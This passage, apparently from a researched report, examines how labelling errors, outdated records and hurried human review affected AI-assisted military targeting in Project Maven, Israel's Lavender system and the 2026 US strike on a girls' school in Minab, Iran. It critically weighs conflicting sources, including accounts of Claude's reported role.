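Bad labels can also make a model look worse than it is. If this model had classified those 50 mislabelled images correctly, the test would have marked all 50 as errors. The model would have scored 90 percent when its true accuracy was 95 percent. With two categories, the true accuracy is *m* + *e*(1 − 2*a*), where *m* is the score (the only one of these values the developers know), *e* is the share of test labels that are wrong and *a* is the share of those wrong labels that the model repeats.

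The error rate for one type of object may be much higher than the average. If all 50 wrong labels are cranes that annotators called launchers, and the test contains only 60 cranes, the model will call at least 50 of the 60 a launcher. A user who sees a score of 95 percent would not expect the software to misidentify most cranes.

This is a shared-source error, so more test images labelled by the same annotators would not reveal it. Specialists would have to relabel a random sample using evidence the first annotators lacked, such as photographs taken on the ground. In a sample of 200 images, they could expect to find about ten wrong labels, enough to show that there was a problem.

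### Maven from 2017 to 2026

The US military was recording more drone video than its analysts could watch. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, approved Project Maven in April 2017, and a Marine colonel, Drew Cukor, ran it. Work wanted the software in the field by the end of the year, and the team sent its first algorithms to Somalia.

Accounts of the early deployments conflict. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported strong praise from military users in the fight against the Islamic State and called the project's success "frankly incredible". But *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review of Manson's book, reports that special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. One reason, Manson said in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), was that the software processed each video frame separately,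 so its detections flickered on and off. The Bulletin may have been describing different users, but Manson's account is more convincing because it is based on hundreds of interviews and includes a specific explanation of the problem.

The operators in Somalia later found some use for the software. During a live raid, it detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. Even so, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong at that stage.

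Google supplied some early algorithms but did not renew its contract after employees protested in 2018. The data company Palantir then built the Maven Smart System, a digital map that combines image detections with other intelligence. In 2022 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to find Russian forces for Ukraine, and sent the Ukrainians 267 possible targets on its busiest day. *Digital Targeting* (King, 2024) argues from the Ukrainian case that armed forces have mostly used AI to process data for targeting, not to automate weapons.

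Two separate programmes now have Maven in their name. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over the image-recognition work, which became a programme of record (an established programme in the defence budget) on 7 November 2023, according to Defense Daily's *Project Maven Transitions to Program of Record* (2023). In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense, Steve Feinberg, ordered the same status for the Maven Smart System. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that his memo set almost two dozen tasks to complete by the end of September, including moving the system's administration from the NGA to the Pentagon's AI office.

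A senior official said that the number of Maven Smart System users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent 2026) reports that the Pentagon declined in late November to say who directed the system. The article mentions Feinberg's order but does not cover whether officials had met the September deadline.

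The split between the two programmes could make wrong labels harder to correct. The NGA has produced the image-recognition models, while the AI office runs the software in which users see and check the results. An officer who notices that the model keeps labelling cranes as launchers can reject those labels on the screen, which protects that day's decisions. But the model will keep making the mistake until somebody passes the correction to the people who train it.

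#### Buying labels

The NGA pays a contractor for much of the labelling. In September 2024 it invited bids for a contract called Sequoia, worth up to $708 million over up to seven years. NGA (2024) called it the agency's largest labelling effort to date and listed Maven among the programmes it would support. A year later the agency chose Enabled Intelligence, a start-up, for three years with an option for four more, according to Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025). Breaking Defense reported that the company's labels will help models find targets of interest in satellite and airborne imagery.

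The $708 million is a ceiling, so the NGA may spend much less. The sum is also weak evidence of the labels' quality. Better evidence would be the share of labels that specialists recheck and how often they disagree with the first annotator.

### What the accuracy figures measured

The most quoted figures come from an Air Force test that Major General Daniel Simpson described in 2021. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that developers trained an experimental program on data from one sensor, which showed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. They then gave it data from another sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but estimated its accuracy at 90 percent.

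Simpson blamed the training data. The labels may all have been correct, but the images were taken from the wrong angle. The test changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles at the same time, so it cannot show how much each change contributed. The article does not connect the program with Maven.

The false confidence is more worrying than the low accuracy, as Simpson said. If a confidence score is reliable, about 90 of every 100 detections marked "90 percent" are correct, but in this test about 25 were. An analyst who checked only the low-confidence detections to save time would have missed most of the errors.

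Military Times reported that, in Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30 percent. Such conditions also make it harder for people to identify objects, so a fair comparison would need the analysts' score in the same conditions. The types of error in the other 40 percent also matter. A reviewer can reject a tractor that the software marked as a tank, but will not find a tank that it missed without searching the whole image.

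These figures are out of date. Image recognition has improved since 2024, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published newer accuracy figures for Maven. The Department of War inspector general's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven* evaluates how the NGA took over the project, but the report is classified and its single recommendation remains open.

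The closest thing to a recent result is a demonstration for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the summer of 2025. Manson told Bateman it showed that Maven algorithms adapted for drones could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. Because the demonstration presented selected successes, it cannot establish an error rate. Manson also told Hendrix that sea spray on a small boat's lens could make the software lose track of a ship.

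### Speed, coverage and change

The best argument for such software is that people cannot look at everything. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar said one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Analysts' 84 percent applies only to the images they see, so if they had time for a tenth of the images, they would find about 8 of every 100 objects. Software that found 60 percent and searched every image would find 60. Those 60 could include civilians whom nobody would otherwise have noticed.

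The system also saves a lot of labour. CSIS quotes an assessment that, in exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one with more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. Manson's reporting suggests that commanders are using the time saved to attack more targets rather than to check them more carefully. According to GZERO Media (2026), the system's capacity rose from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 with language models added, while the ability to cross-check them eroded. One officer quoted by Kraus described approving the algorithm's conclusions as "Accept. Accept. Accept."

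Software could also help with out-of-date records. It can compare new and old images of a listed building and flag a new wall, a playground or a different pattern of traffic for an analyst to check. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts hope that automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps could find anomalies too. This would be better than waiting for somebody to notice that a clinic has moved into a storehouse, but it would work less well for changes that are invisible from above. In Belgrade, for example, the Chinese embassy looked like an ordinary office building in satellite images.

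### Whether a wrong label has killed anyone

Investigators do not appear to have publicly traced any death to a wrong image label. Some of Maven's supporters argue that people have died because the system was not in use. After an American drone strike carried out without Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, a member of the project's team wrote that the civilians would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the technology. This is possible, but only if the software would have recognised what the people watching the video did not.

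The lack of a known case is weak evidence that none has occurred. Maven has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years, and its budget is classified. A death would also be hard to trace to a label. Manson notes that the system tags every piece of data, which could help investigators identify which detection an officer accepted. They would also need the version of the model running that day and its training images to find out why it produced that detection. Even then, they might find no single label to blame, because a model's tendency to classify a crane as a launcher comes from many images.

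## Lavender and its training labels

In Project Maven, a wrong label can teach software to mistake a crane for a missile launcher. The Israeli system Lavender rated people instead of objects, and the label in dispute was "Hamas operative". *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), published in +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call, describes the system based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. The IDF replied that Lavender is only a database and denied much of what the officers said.

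### A score for almost everyone in Gaza

In earlier wars, the officers said, the army bombed only senior commanders in their homes. An analyst first had to gather evidence of the man's rank, find his house and establish when he was there. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people in Israel, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target of this kind. But it had not routinely tracked the junior members and did not know who they were. The officers described how Lavender filled the gap:

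1. The software analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.
2. Officers set a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target. At its peak, the list held 37,000 people.
3. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people by hand and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the list without looking at the intelligence behind each name.
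4. Before a strike on a junior suspect, an officer checked that the target was a man, for example by listening to his voice. A senior officer called "B." said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and reviewed dozens a day.

Ten people spending 20 seconds on each name could have checked all 37,000 in about 21 hours. At an hour per name, 100 analysts working eight-hour days would have needed 46 days. A proper review was possible, but not at the speed commanders wanted. B. said his superiors shouted at officers to bring more targets, and that on days when targets ran out, "we attacked at a lower threshold".

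### Who counted as a "Hamas operative"

The best technical evidence comes from the Israeli military, in a February 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, its signals intelligence unit. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined the presentation, which described a tool "for finding new terrorists", and believes that the tool was Lavender or a close relative. The tool used positive-unlabelled learning, in which only the known militants have a label. Everyone else is an unsorted mixture of civilians and undiscovered militants, and the software ranks them by their resemblance to the known militants. In Maven's image labelling, by contrast, an annotator who labels launchers also labels cranes, so the software has examples of both.

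Lavender's output depends heavily on whose data it was trained on. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told the journalist Yuval Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training examples included civil-defence workers and employees of the Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not consider militants. Hamas governed Gaza, so many people with ordinary public jobs worked under it.

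A civil-defence worker's phone might show calls at all hours, trips to the sites of recent airstrikes and frequent contact with the police. If the software learns these patterns as signs of a militant, it will also give high scores to ambulance drivers and to engineers who repair broken water pipes. The loose label thus endangers people who were never in the training data and never worked for Hamas. The method uses no labelled civilians, so the software has no confirmed examples of rescue workers from which to learn the difference.

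War can make the scores less accurate. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200, lists changing phones every few months and moving house often as examples of features that could raise a person's rating in a "target machine". The book doesn't name Lavender, so the system may not have used these features. If it did, and if it had been trained on data from a quieter period, its scores would have risen for families who had fled their homes and lost their phones.

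Abraham's sources also said that Lavender sometimes misidentified people. It marked men who had the same name and nickname as a militant, or who used a phone that had once belonged to one. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or "just a random man". The check for a male voice could not catch any of these errors. At Takhar, analysts had made a similar mistake with a single SIM card, even after spending time on the case.

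### What "90 percent" can mean

Ten percent of 37,000 is 3,700 people, which is an uncertain estimate of how many names were wrong. It is not a death toll, because 37,000 was the largest number of potential targets and the army has not published how many of them it attacked.

The staff drew their sample from people whom Lavender had already marked, so the 90 percent is the share of flags that were correct. An officer needs this figure and can use it without the base-rate calculation that SKYNET's false-alarm rate required. Chance alone makes it slightly imprecise. If the sample held 300 people, the true share could lie between about 87 and 93 percent, which would mean roughly 2,400 to 5,000 wrong names on the full list.

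The definition matters more. Abraham reports in one place that the sample measured "affiliation with Hamas", and in another that the remaining 10 percent were not members of its military wing. These tests differ because a police officer in Gaza could be affiliated with Hamas without belonging to its military wing. The following sample is invented to show the effect of this difference.

| Person marked | Number in sample | Correct if the test is "affiliated with Hamas" | Correct if the test is "fighter" |
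|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| Police officer or civil-defence worker | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| No connection | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 300 | 270 (90%) | 210 (70%) |

On the stricter test, 11,100 of the 37,000 would be wrong. If the staff who checked the sample used the same loose definition as the people who chose the training examples, they would have counted the system's worst mistakes as successes, which would be a shared-source error.

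The figure also goes out of date when the threshold changes. Suppose the sample came from a list of 20,000 people, of whom 2,000 were wrong. Officers then lower the threshold and add 17,000 people with weaker scores, of whom 70 percent are correct. This adds 5,100 errors and leaves the whole list about 81 percent correct. Nobody has said publicly which threshold applied when the staff took their sample. B. said that when the army defined an operative more broadly, the machine began to produce "all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers".

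### From a wrong name to a bombed house

Lavender produced names, and a separate tool called "Where's Daddy?" helped officers decide where to bomb. Officers entered the names of marked people, and the software tracked their phones and alerted an officer when one of them seemed to have entered his family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military used a tool with this function but could not confirm other technical details.

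The sources said the army often bombed junior suspects at home, at night, because that was the easiest place to find them. It used unguided bombs to save expensive ones, which usually meant destroying the whole house. Two sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. Relatively low-ranking officers could add names to the tracking software. One recalled adding about 1,200 on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

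Each step added its own error. The marked man might have lent his phone to someone, and even a correct alert could be hours old. One source described a target who was at home at 8 p.m. but had moved with his family to another house by the time the air force struck at 3 a.m. Two other families with children were in the building it hit. Three sources said they had witnessed a strike on a private home that turned out not to contain the target.

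Suppose the name is right 90 percent of the time, the right man still has the phone 90 percent of the time, and he is still at home when the bomb lands 90 percent of the time. If these errors are independent, about 73 percent of strikes would hit an actual militant. Only the first figure comes from the officers, and the other two are assumptions. The sample check could not have measured them because it tested only the names.

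The army also lacked information it needed to learn from its mistakes. After attacks on senior commanders, intelligence staff listened to relatives' phone calls to find out who had died. The sources said that the army skipped this step for junior suspects to save time, so it often did not know whether the target was dead, let alone whether he had been a militant. In those cases, nobody could use a mistaken strike to identify and remove a bad example from the training data.

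### The population figures behind the estimates

Before bombing a house, officers needed an estimate of how many civilians were inside. According to Abraham's sources, software took the number of people who had lived there before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had apparently left. If half the neighbourhood had left, a house where ten people had lived was counted as holding five. To save time, nobody watched the house to check the estimate.

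An average of this kind is a poor estimate of how many people are in a single home, because families tend to leave or stay together. If half the families in a street have left, a house where ten people lived probably holds ten people or none. B. said the limit for a junior target fell to five civilians for a time. Under that limit, an estimate of five would have permitted a strike on a house that still held ten, which should have been ruled out. The method also missed people who had moved in. One source said the army had bombed a house without knowing that several families were hiding there together.

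The army used mobile phone data, at least in part, to estimate what share of residents had left. Its map divided Gaza into 620 blocks, coloured by the extent of evacuation. Human Rights Watch points out that locating phones from cell towers is imprecise, and that power cuts and network damage made it more so. Before the war, Gaza had about 1.04 million active mobile subscriptions, fewer than one for every two people. If the software treated a phone with a flat battery as one that had left, a block full of people without electricity would look empty.

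In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found what appeared to be some of the underlying data in the source code of the Israeli military's evacuation website, where someone had apparently put it by mistake. For each of the 620 blocks, the data gave population figures, civilian movements, the army's presence and a running total of attacks. It also listed the surnames of the largest extended families. The population figures matched ten-year-old census data.

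A population that grows by 2.5 percent a year is 28 percent larger after ten years, so uncorrected ten-year-old figures could omit more than a fifth of residents. Human Rights Watch could not confirm what the military used the file for, and officers may have had newer numbers. But the file resembles what journalists had described, and it shows that a system connected with the evacuation at least contained old figures. One of Abraham's sources said that the model for counting residents "was not connected to reality", and that the army used it anyway because it was faster.

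### The Israeli military's reply

The IDF answered the allegations in a statement to the *Guardian*, which had published the officers' accounts too. In June 2024 the IDF (2024) published a longer explanation, which it last updated on 19 October 2026. Together they make the following case:

- Lavender is a "general-purpose database" that organises and cross-references intelligence from existing sources. Staff update it regularly and verify its data. It is "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack".
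- The military does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one.
- A person's presence in the database is not enough to make him a target. A trained analyst must examine the case independently, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result.
- Lawful human targets are members of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, and people who take a direct part in hostilities.
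- An operational commander decides whether to strike. Staff must weigh the military advantage against the expected civilian harm for each strike, and may not do so by category.
- Most of the munitions are precision-guided. Unguided bombs are standard in developed armies, and aircraft systems calculate where to release them.
- Hamas places its fighters and equipment among civilians. The IDF "outright rejects" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.
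- The tools make analysts better informed and reduce the risk of errors.

### What each account would have to show

Much of the military's reply concerns what the rules require, while the officers described what people did. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, reconciles the two accounts by arguing that the military correctly explains what the tools were for, and the officers explain how their colleagues used them under pressure. This reconciles the accounts on several points. The rules may have required an independent examination that lasted 20 seconds in practice. The military also denied that Lavender is a list of "confirmed" operatives, but it could still be a list of suspected ones, as the officers described.

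The IDF denies using AI to predict whether a person is a terrorist, but the Unit 8200 officer who presented the tool in 2023 said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." A separate NZ Herald report also describes Lavender as a machine-learning tool that uses a percentage score. Israel has likened the system to a glorified Excel sheet, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), but a spreadsheet can hold scores and sort people by them. The IDF's denial is hard to believe unless it shows that another program calculated the scores or that the tool in the presentation was not Lavender.

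The officers' account also has weaknesses, since all six spoke anonymously to one journalist. Cox, a former military lawyer who replied to Elliott, warned that unnamed sources may be biased or poorly informed. The officers' motives seem to have varied, which makes their account more credible. Abraham told the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) that some of his sources felt they had committed crimes, while others "don't see what's wrong with what they did". B. was closer to the second group on this point, since he trusted the software more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Because he defended the system, he had little reason to invent its 10 percent error rate.

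The sources also disagree about timing. One said the mass bombing of junior suspects lasted only a week or two at the start of the war. But approval to adopt Lavender's list came about two weeks in, and another source said tens of thousands of names entered the tracking software some weeks after the war began. If the bombing stopped early, Lavender's unchecked list may have led to far fewer strikes than the figure of 37,000 suggests.

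Elliott tried to use public numbers to test the claim that reviews were hasty. The air force announced 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and he guessed that about ten military lawyers were on duty at once. That gives each lawyer about 17 minutes per target, which is short but far longer than 20 seconds. Those hours came before the reported approval of Lavender, and Cox points out that not every target file needs a lawyer. The calculation shows that the army was in a hurry, but it cannot confirm what the officers said about Lavender.

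The military's own records could settle most of this dispute. If analysts examined each name independently and the system was wrong about one time in ten, they should have rejected about a tenth of its suggestions. A rejection rate near zero would support the officers' account. The Israeli academic Tal Mimran says that lawyers and commanders do sometimes return proposed targets, but he gives no rate. The IDF could publish the rate, the typical time spent on a name and the definition behind the training examples without exposing intelligence sources. To back their account, the officers would need the written order that approved the list or the results of the sample check. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* observes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the military opens its systems.

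### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later publications have added witnesses and context, but some rely on earlier accounts and so do not confirm them independently. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) lists loose target definitions and a 10 percent error margin among Lavender's features, but it takes these from earlier accounts and cannot corroborate them. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the computer scientist Rainer Rehak explains the scoring as Human Rights Watch does, and he too draws on journalists' investigations.

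The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) attributes individual strikes to Lavender, including one that killed the family of a man named Obeid. The case most lacks evidence of this kind. Survivors can establish who died and whether the target was a militant, but not which software flagged him. To connect a death to a training label, investigators would need the target's score and the features that raised it.

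Another investigation by +972 Magazine, published in September 2025, found that a classified army database listed only one in four of some 6,000 detainees from Gaza as militants. The figure shows how many people in Gaza can come under suspicion without being militants, even by the army's own count. It is not an error rate for Lavender, because soldiers may detain people on much weaker grounds than the law requires for killing them.

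The largest new body of testimony is the documentary *NAZA* (Abraham and Szor, 2026), named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Abraham and Szor say they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, and that in many cases the target turned out not to have been in the house. This supports the earlier accounts of old location data, but the 24 may include some of the original six, because the directors had already published part of the testimony as news reports.

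Abraham and Szor also argue that the killing of civilians was intentional and not a by-product of the war. Ben Daniel (2026) agrees in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, and adds that human approval means little when officers approve targets by the thousand. He cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war, in which the chief of staff reported 1,500 targets struck and Prime Minister Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. By 10 November 2023, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets. That total included buildings and other sites as well as people, so it does not measure Lavender's output, but it makes the officers' accounts of pressure for more names easier to believe.

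Human Rights Watch (2026) has called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. The IDF denies that it uses Lavender as the basis for any targeting decision, so it could reply that it already complies.

Better labels would have prevented only some of the deaths the officers described. One officer gave the example of a house with one Hamas member and ten civilians. If the army bombed 100 such houses and had wrongly marked ten of the men, 1,010 civilians would die, counting the ten in each house and the ten men. Perfect labels would save 110 of them by preventing the ten mistaken strikes. The other 900 would still die because the army had decided to bomb junior militants at home with their families.

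## The Minab school strike, 2026

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, the United States struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. More than 150 people died, most of them children. The school shares a block with a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) navy, and its building used to belong to the base. The building's military label had therefore once been accurate, unlike the label "Hamas operative" in Lavender's training data, which was reportedly too loose from the start. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that, according to the preliminary findings of the military's investigation, officers at Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated DIA data.

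Strong evidence indicates that the United States was responsible for the strike, although President Trump at first blamed Iran and in July suggested that pictures of American missile fragments at the site could be "AI generated". The United States was the only country in the war that used Tomahawk cruise missiles, and The New York Times verified a video of one hitting the base beside the school. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that within a week of the strike, the military's initial damage assessment also indicated that the United States was responsible. The reasons for the mistake are less certain, because nearly all the details come from unnamed officials and the Pentagon has not published its investigation.

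### Deaths and missiles

Most of the early death tolls came from Iranian authorities. State media counted 168 children and 14 teachers, according to *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, by Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore. The New York Times cited Iranian officials for a total of at least 175 dead, and ProPublica cited Iranian health officials for more than 165 dead and nearly 100 wounded. These figures roughly agree, but this is weak confirmation because they may all come from one count.

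In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation and reported that at least 123 children had died. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises that report and puts the total at more than 150. A minimum of 123 is consistent with a count of 168, but nobody seems to have explained the difference of 45 children.

The number of missiles is also unsettled. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) gives only "at least one". The Independent counts at least six hits inside the naval compound and one on the school, based on satellite images. Erfan reports that two Tomahawks struck the school and its grounds. The Independent and Erfan can both be right if the second missile landed in the schoolyard.

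According to a photo caption in The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school*, the school was attacked twice, 40 minutes apart. If so, the second missile could have hit rescuers and parents. But a caption is weak evidence, and its writer may have confused the school with the base, where The New York Times found a second round of strikes within about two hours of the first.

The missile probably hit the point planners had chosen rather than going astray. The damage to the school looked like the result of a precision strike, and the DIA "target coding" that Central Command received labelled the school building itself as a military target.

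### How the building changed

The physical changes at the site are the best-documented part of the case, because journalists could examine satellite images without relying on officials. The New York Times dated the fence between the building and the base to between 2013 and 2016. A *Washington Post* analysis, republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), dated the new entrances more closely and found the play area on Google Earth. The account of what happened inside the American databases comes from The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a *Los Angeles Times* report on the investigation.

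| Date | At the site | In American records |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fence | The building is part of the naval base | Analysts classify it as a naval facility |
| 2013 to 2016 | A fence separates the building from the base | No known change |
| Mid-2015 to early 2016 | The building gets its own entrances | No known change |
| 2017 | A play area is visible | No known change |
| 2019 | The building is a school | An analyst notes the change in a tool with no link to the target database |
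| Dates not public | | Staff review the building several times, but nobody updates the database |
| 2022 | New walls separate a clinic from the buildings around it | No known change |
| 28 February 2026 | The missile hits the school | The target data still label the building as military |

Nobody has established exactly when the school opened. By the time of the strike, the watchtowers near the building had gone, and it had three public entrances, a sports field painted on asphalt, and blue and pink walls. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes the changes in the satellite images as "subtle". That is hard to accept for the fence, entrances and sports field together, at least if an analyst was trying to work out what the building was for, though it may be true of the fence alone.

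The age of the images alone does not explain the mistake, because they probably showed that the site had changed. According to The Decoder, the imagery behind the strike was seven years old, which dates it to about 2019. By then the fence was at least two years old and the play area was visible, and an American analyst noticed the change that year. Newer images would have given staff another chance to notice it.

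Several reviews took place without an update, which is harder to explain. The reviewers may have been checking the base rather than the building. If the target database described the whole compound as one facility, someone had to notice that the base had shrunk, and a reviewer who confirmed that the IRGC navy was still there would have been right. If the building had its own record, an analyst only needed to change its function code, and the failure to do so is more serious. Public accounts do not show whether the building had its own record.

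### Why the 2019 note went nowhere

The analyst who noticed the school recorded it in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to MIDB, the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders who later approved the target. According to The Decoder, at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB.

MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. For the note to change the school's record, somebody had to copy it into a change request and the responsible producer had to accept it. It is not publicly known whether the analyst sent a request that the producer ignored, or thought the note was enough and never sent one.

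American forces had worked from old records before. In the mid-2010s, some target data for Syria were 10 or 20 years old. In Iran, the intelligence agencies' priorities made the problem worse. The DIA had concentrated on Iran's missiles, and on China and North Korea, while Iran's navy was a lower priority. Trump then made the navy a main target of the war, so the war plan relied on records that the DIA had given less attention.

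The DIA is supposed to replace MIDB with MARS, a more automated system, but the replacement is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported long-standing deficiencies in 2020. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws and the delay, a DIA spokesperson did not answer directly but cited the thorough work of the agency's analysts. That reply does not address the problem in this case, where an analyst had done the work but the result was in the wrong place.

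MARS might have helped, but its delay is weaker evidence of a cause than it seems. A new database would have caught the error only if it received notes from the tool the analyst used. The software could not accept every note automatically, because a mistaken one could remove a real military site from the database or turn a school into a target. It would have to show the conflict to a person with the authority to resolve it. That person could still ignore the alert, and commanders reportedly ignored a different kind of alert before the attack on Minab.

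### The bypassed warnings

CNN reported in July that senior officers had received messages warning that the intelligence behind the Iranian target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", as quoted by Common Dreams. The officers put the targets on a strike list anyway. Three sources described the warnings, and two said senior commanders had bypassed them for "expediency", to avoid delaying the target lists at the start of the war. Harici, a Turkish outlet, describes the warnings as automated. Several other outlets retold the story, all relying on CNN's three sources.

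CNN's account and the account of the missing note could both be true. The commanders may not have known that the building was a school, because the 2019 note was in another system. But if CNN's sources are right, they did know that the intelligence was too old to trust. Under American doctrine, staff should have taken targets with expired intelligence off the list.

The sources told Cohen that ignoring the warnings had directly contributed to the strike. Their account does not include the wording of the warning for this building. A warning that the school's own record had expired would have given officers a clear reason to stop, while a general warning about hundreds of Iranian targets would have been easier to dismiss, especially if most targets on the list had one. Adil Haque, a law professor at Rutgers University, said the intelligence on many of the targets was more than a decade old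 and called the decision to go ahead "inexcusable".

#### How long a new check would have taken

The US military hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, called the effort nearly "double the scale" of the opening of the 2003 Iraq war. Planners had chosen many of the targets beforehand, so the pace of the strikes is a poor guide to how long anyone had to examine them. A letter of 24 July from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) refers to "preselected lists of targets" for the initial strikes.

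Vetting all 1,000 targets again would still have been a large job. At about 20 targets per batch, the intelligence agencies would have had about 50 batches to review. If they could have handled five at once, they would have needed 20 days at the 48-hour pace for urgent requests, or 100 working days at the normal ten-day pace.

A narrower check would have been much quicker. If an analyst needed ten minutes to compare each target with a recent satellite image, 21 analysts could have looked at all 1,000 in one eight-hour day. They would have missed changes that are invisible from above, but they would probably have seen a sports field. Both estimates assume that every target needed a new check, and the number that did is not public.

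The need for speed is also a poor excuse on the first day of a war that the United States chose to start. Once fighting has begun, a launcher may drive away while analysts check its surroundings, but a building on a naval base will still be there the next day. Even if the date of the attack was fixed, the planners could have postponed this one strike and hit the other targets on time.

One former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting before the first strikes of a new campaign, The Decoder reports. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but nobody has established whether it asked for the optional vetting. According to The New York Times, officers should update older DIA data with images or data from the NGA. Investigators were also examining the NGA's work. At least three organisations, the DIA, the NGA and Central Command, could therefore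 have checked the record, and each could have assumed that another had confirmed the building was still military.

A Tomahawk has no crew who might see children in a playground and hold fire, so Central Command had to find the mistake before the launch.

### What Maven and Claude did in Iran

By the start of the war, the Maven Smart System was in use at every American regional command, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). In the military's public demonstrations, a user selects an AI-detected target and compares nearby aircraft or other weapons by time, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch its effects, as CSIS describes. One program covers much of a process that once went through several offices.

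In late 2024, the Maven technology gained access to Claude, a large language model made by the company Anthropic. Accounts of what Claude did in the Iran campaign differ:

- It identified points of interest for intelligence officers but did not directly create targets, according to The New York Times.
- Central Command used it for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles. This comes from the *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted by Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*
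- It ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike, Military Times reported.
- With Maven, it could generate lists of a chosen kind of target, such as radar stations, and rank them. After an attack it could review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.
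- It suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder.

Some of the disagreement may be over what "target identification" means. It can mean finding an unknown launcher in an image or picking a known naval building out of a database. Software that does the second has not created a target in the sense The New York Times seems to intend, but it has still influenced which targets an officer sees first.

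The figure of 1,000 suggestions is the least convincing detail, because it matches the number of targets that American forces hit that day and much of the target list existed before the war. Military Times, citing the *Washington Post*, makes a different claim, that the software produced hundreds of coordinates in the first 24 hours. The Arms Control Association describes functions that were available to commanders, but its description does not establish which of them Central Command used, or that anyone used them to put the school on a list.

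Hours before the attack, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude after a dispute with Anthropic. According to the Arms Control Association, the company had refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Olson reports that removing the model from the Pentagon's systems would take months, so Central Command kept using it.

### Human error and reliance on AI

In March, officials told The New York Times that investigators had looked at whether AI or other software was to blame. They thought that unlikely and attributed the strike to a kind of human error common in wartime. Semafor's sources blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists before a war, and thought AI would probably not have made this mistake.

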